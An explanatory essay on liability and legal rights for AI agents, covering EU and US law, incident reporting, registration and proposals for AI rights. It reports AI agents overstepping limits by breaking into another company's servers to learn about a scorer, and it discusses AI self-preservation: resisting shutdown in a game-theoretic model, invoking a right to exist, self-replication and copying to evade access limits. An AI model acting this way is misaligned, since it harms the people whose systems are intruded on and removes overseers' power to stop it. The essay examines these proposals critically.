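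In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made it easier to prove a company was at fault, but it withdrew them in 2025. Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing them back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member, Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI companies to the makers of exploding phone chargers. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and doesn't decide who compensates the traveller.

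Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have extended the debate to harm that agents cause during testing. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to that problem too. Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI, because only natural persons can claim for their losses, and a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market.

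### Incident reports and official guidance

Lawsuits compensate people one at a time, but incident reports can show that the same agent is making the same mistake in many places. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

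Neither law covers ordinary agent mistakes. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have had to meet that last test to qualify. Ten thousand overpriced hotel rooms would cost travellers $6 million and meet none of these tests. SB 53 also doesn't compensate victims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away liability provisions to pass it.

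Chan, Wei and colleagues propose a broader system in which sites and even other agents could report problems. The hotel might report that one developer's agents keep disputing their bookings. This would be especially useful if those agents ran on people's own computers, where no deployer can watch them. Aviation's confidential reports are one model for persuading companies to admit mistakes. But agents could also produce thousands of convincing false reports, so the people running the system would need a way to check who sent them.

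Official guidance so far deals more with good practice than with compensation. In the United States, NIST started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026 and has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that the paper listed five areas to work on but didn't yet include instructions for organisations on how to do that work.

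Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is more practical. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before they deploy it, assign responsibility to named people, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for. The framework is voluntary, so it gives the traveller no right to a refund, though a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

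### Is there a full liability regime anywhere?

Otsuka and colleagues claim that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, but they compared only five jurisdictions and listed mainly rules on identity, labelling and security. Even without a dedicated framework, some law applies to agents' actions or soon will. Contract law probably binds the traveller to the hotel, AB 316 removes a possible defence, and the EU directive will soon cover some kinds of harm without proof of fault.

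The claim holds up better if it means a complete set of rules for delegated agents. Those rules would have to decide who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, cover purely financial losses, and divide responsibility along a chain of agents from different companies. None of the American, European or Singaporean measures described here does all three. Reid and colleagues similarly find that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks that arise when agents meet on the open internet. Dedicated rules may not be necessary, because courts can extend old ones case by case, though few travellers will pay a lawyer to recover a loss as small as $600.

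### Strict liability or registration

Strict liability would make deployers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they had been careful. Suppose a deployer's agents make 10,000 bookings a year and 2% are mistakes that cost $600 each, or $120,000 in total. Better checking that costs $50,000 and halves the mistakes would prevent $60,000 in losses. A deployer that has to pay for the mistakes will add the checking, but one whose customers pay for them may not.

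It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. If deployers had to refund every disappointing hotel, they would be paying for differences in taste, and cautious companies might stop offering agents that can spend money. A narrower rule could make deployers liable only when an agent exceeds a recorded limit. That would protect a traveller who had set a $600 maximum but not one who asked only for "a good hotel", so deployers should probably have to ask for a limit before an agent spends money. The EU directive is a useful model for cases involving several companies, because it lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

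Registration would link each agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare this to licence plates, and note that the name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a purpose such as legal action. But registration doesn't determine who is at fault, and the hotel already has the traveller's name and card. Registration would be more useful against an agent that floods a hotel with fake reservations from an anonymous account, although anyone planning to do that could register with a stolen identity or not register at all.

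For the hotel booking, strict liability with a recorded limit would therefore help much more than registration. It would help less when people run open-source agents at home, because the deployer is then the user, who may have no insurance and little money. Sites could treat registration like agent IDs and ask for it only before costly actions, such as reserving 20 rooms without a deposit, instead of making every hobbyist register.

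## Could the freedom belong to the agent itself?

When the Lisbon traveller's agent enters an airline's site, it uses the traveller's freedom. The delegation principle and the Ninth Circuit's view of the agent as a tool both assume this. Some lawyers and philosophers ask whether an AI system could instead have rights of its own, which sites and even its user would have to respect.

A borrowed freedom ends when the traveller revokes it, so the traveller can shut the agent down halfway through a search without giving a reason. An agent with its own freedom would lose access to the traveller's card but could keep searching, and the traveller might need legal grounds to stop it. A borrowed freedom also can't exceed the traveller's own. If the airline has banned the traveller, the ban also covers the traveller's agent, but it wouldn't cover an agent with its own right to enter.

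In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo examine four possible grounds for such rights, none of which requires an agent to be conscious. The first extends the law of agency, which comes close to a borrowed freedom. The second is that agents increasingly affect the world, and giving them rights and duties might help settle who is responsible. The third treats agents as a distinct kind of entity that may deserve protection, partly because they could help large groups of people cooperate. The fourth presents rights as a counterweight to corporate power. But while a few companies run most agents, giving every agent rights could strengthen those companies.

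### Rights for the agent's own sake

In *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, Tomlinson and Torrance asked AI systems what rights they should have. In 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each drafted a list modelled on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. ChatGPT merged the lists, and all three revised the result until they agreed on 21 articles.

Article 1 protects AI systems from "unwarranted deactivation" while they work within their designed parameters. Article 6 lets them control how others use the data they process, subject to ethical standards and privacy rules. That right covers only data a system already has, so it wouldn't give an agent access to new sources. But in one of the paper's invented scenarios, a disease-tracking system cites Article 15, on global cooperation, to request health data directly from institutions in several countries, and some governments object.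 Tomlinson and Torrance leave that dispute open.

No article mentions movement, although Article 13 of the human declaration guarantees it. Before drafting, the models had read a discussion of the human declaration that omits Article 13, which may explain the gap. They had also read a section arguing that AI should have rights. A different introduction might have produced a different list, so this one is poor evidence of what the models want, if they want anything.

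*The Rights of Sentient Machines* (Holman, 2026) makes the only explicit claim to free movement. Holman, a British technology lawyer, rewrites the European Convention on Human Rights for machines. The draft's Article 5 gives a machine the freedom to inhabit hardware, databases and networks "of its choosing", within the law. This condition limits the right considerably. A machine still couldn't install itself on an airline's server without permission, just as a person with freedom of movement can't walk into a stranger's house. Article 10 would let machines receive information without interference from public authorities, but a privately owned airline could still refuse to answer their requests.

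These rights would belong only to sentient machines, and Holman doesn't believe any exist yet. The proposed test for sentience has three parts: the machine's behaviour, measurements of its inner workings, and, if it passes those, its account of itself. The second part looks for repeatable electronic responses without trying to explain how they produce sentience. A spreadsheet also gives repeatable responses, so this part would need much more detail to be useful.

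### Rights for human safety

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a case that doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. They are concerned with future systems at least as capable as people, which pursue long-term goals that differ from ours. A company would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system would have a reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game with invented payoffs:

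| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone.

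Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would fail by itself because it takes value from humans without creating any. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but for that arrangement to last, the AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying and humans must get more than 3,000 from using it. A total of 5,000 could be split with 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans, but a total of 3,999 is too small, since giving the AI even 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

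They propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, for example. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than an attack would bring. This calculation treats future gains as equal to immediate ones and assumes that people have something the AI wants to buy. Even then, either side may attack if it expects the other to attack.

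Salib and Goldstein do not propose a right to move or to obtain information, but an AI with money and enforceable contracts could rent a server or subscribe to a newspaper, as a company does. They oppose giving AI a right to copy itself. Denying that right would also restrict an AI's movement, because migration begins with a copy on the new machine.

| Proposal | Movement | Information | Continued operation |
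|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and Torrance | No article | Control over data the AI already processes | No "unwarranted deactivation" |
| Holman | Freedom to inhabit chosen hardware and networks, within the law | Freedom to receive it without state interference | No switching off, except as a court's sentence for a crime |
| Salib and Goldstein | No right proposed; no right to copy itself | No right proposed | A right against shutdown isn't enough; AI could sue over its destruction |

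The safety argument applies to systems with lasting goals of their own and enough power that people couldn't easily control them. It has little bearing on an agent that books flights, which has no use for wages once it has bought the ticket. Even the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on tasks OpenAI had given them, so a right to own property probably wouldn't have changed their behaviour.

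### Uncertain interests

Nobody has settled whether any AI system has interests that a right could protect. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for having interests or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain. Scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. In some theories it depends on how information flows through a mind, and in others on the mind's relationship with a body. Salib and Goldstein see this uncertainty as a reason to base rights on behaviour, which people can observe.

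Behaviour is weak evidence of interests, though. Holman says safety tests of OpenAI's o1 model revealed a "desire for self-replication". But an agent may copy itself because copying helps with its task, just as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer.

The uncertainty is also a reason for caution, since denying protection to a system that can suffer would be a serious wrong. But this caution wouldn't establish a right to move freely, because a developer could avoid causing an agent distress without letting it visit websites or read anyone's files. A claim to free movement would need evidence that confinement itself harms the agent, and none of these proposals includes any.

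### Rights that multiply

Copying makes it hard to say who holds a right. Tomlinson and Torrance ask what rights identical copies should have but don't answer the question in their declaration. If each running copy has a right to continue, a coding agent that starts ten helpers creates ten new right-holders, and its user can't simply close the program when the work is done. If the right belongs to the stored model, the user can stop every copy as long as the file survives. That right would be easy to honour but might be worth little to the AI, because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a company forbidden to delete a model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor.

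An agent with its own rights of access could also multiply them by copying itself. Suppose an airline allows each agent 20 fare searches a day. An agent that needs 840 could make 41 copies of itself, and the 42 agents could run them all. If the freedom is instead borrowed from a traveller, the airline can count searches per traveller, so extra copies gain nothing. At the extreme, a program that doubled every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days, if it could find enough computers.

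### The power to stop a system

In one of Tomlinson and Torrance's scenarios, an AI has successfully managed critical infrastructure around the world for five years. A newly elected government wants to return to human managers, and the AI cites its right to exist. Tomlinson and Torrance argue that giving rights to AI needn't take any away from people, and compare doing so with New Zealand's grant of legal personhood to the Whanganui River. In this scenario, however, a right that kept the AI running would take away the government's power to switch it off. Article 18 also reduces human oversight to advice, which wouldn't have stopped agents that were breaking into another company.

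Holman's draft leaves more room for intervention, because it allows lawful detention to prevent a crime or stop harmful code from spreading. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours, so a developer would need to be able to pause agents before going to court. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI could claim compensation for wrongful destruction, which might make staff hesitate during an emergency. Salib and Goldstein would pair rights with duties, such as cooperating with monitoring and not improving itself without human oversight. They also expect that people would override these rights if AI systems did something frightening enough.

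### Who answers for the harm?

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity" (Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He also said that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. The science doesn't support that much certainty, but his warning about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim.

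Suppose the agent that overpaid for the Oslo hotel were a legal person with $50 in its account. If the law held only the agent responsible for the $600 loss, the traveller would recover $50 and the developer would pay nothing. Air Canada tried a similar argument about its chatbot.

Companies are faceless too, and the law deals with that by letting people sue them and take their assets. Personhood for agents could work the same way if the developer still owed the other $550. The traveller could then sue the agent as well, and no one else would be released from liability. But developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for a version that did release them, and to leave their agents with very little money.

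Su and Teo also address the objection that the law could impose duties on AI systems without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein would reply that penalties can't deter a system with nothing to lose. For most current agents, a simpler solution is to penalise the people and companies behind them.

### An agent nobody claims

That solution fails if nobody can find those people. Suppose the Lisbon traveller dies while the agent is still checking fares every six hours, and its refresh token keeps renewing its access to the airline account. A human agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies or when the agent learns of the death, but the software may never be notified. The same problem could arise with a forgotten helper agent or a program that copied itself onto machines its developer doesn't control.

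Such an agent can't rely on the delegation principle, because nobody is currently delegating anything to it. It may still be somebody's property. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems today belong to the companies that create them, so the agent often has an owner who hasn't been identified.

An agent without a principal has only the access that each site's operator chooses to offer. A site that serves its timetable to anyone may serve it to this agent too. Some sites even invite agents. Moltbook, for example, is a social network built for them. Paid access is less secure. If the agent bought a newspaper subscription with cryptocurrency it controlled, the newspaper could keep the money and cancel the subscription, and the agent couldn't sue.

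There are good reasons to give such an agent less freedom than an anonymous person. It can't compensate anyone it harms, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the agent couldn't violate the main US hacking law, because it isn't a person. Sites could reasonably let it read public pages at a limited rate but refuse to let it post or buy. Login providers could require users to renew long-lasting permissions, so that a dead user's agent eventually loses access to private accounts.

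The last limit is the computer the agent runs on, which somebody owns and powers. A hosting company that finds an unclaimed agent could pause it, save its state and try to contact the customer who started it. If nobody responds within, say, 30 days, the company could delete it. Saving the state would also leave time to reconsider if evidence emerged that the agent had interests of its own. This wouldn't work for an agent on hijacked computers, whose owners may not know it is there and should be free to remove it as soon as they find it.
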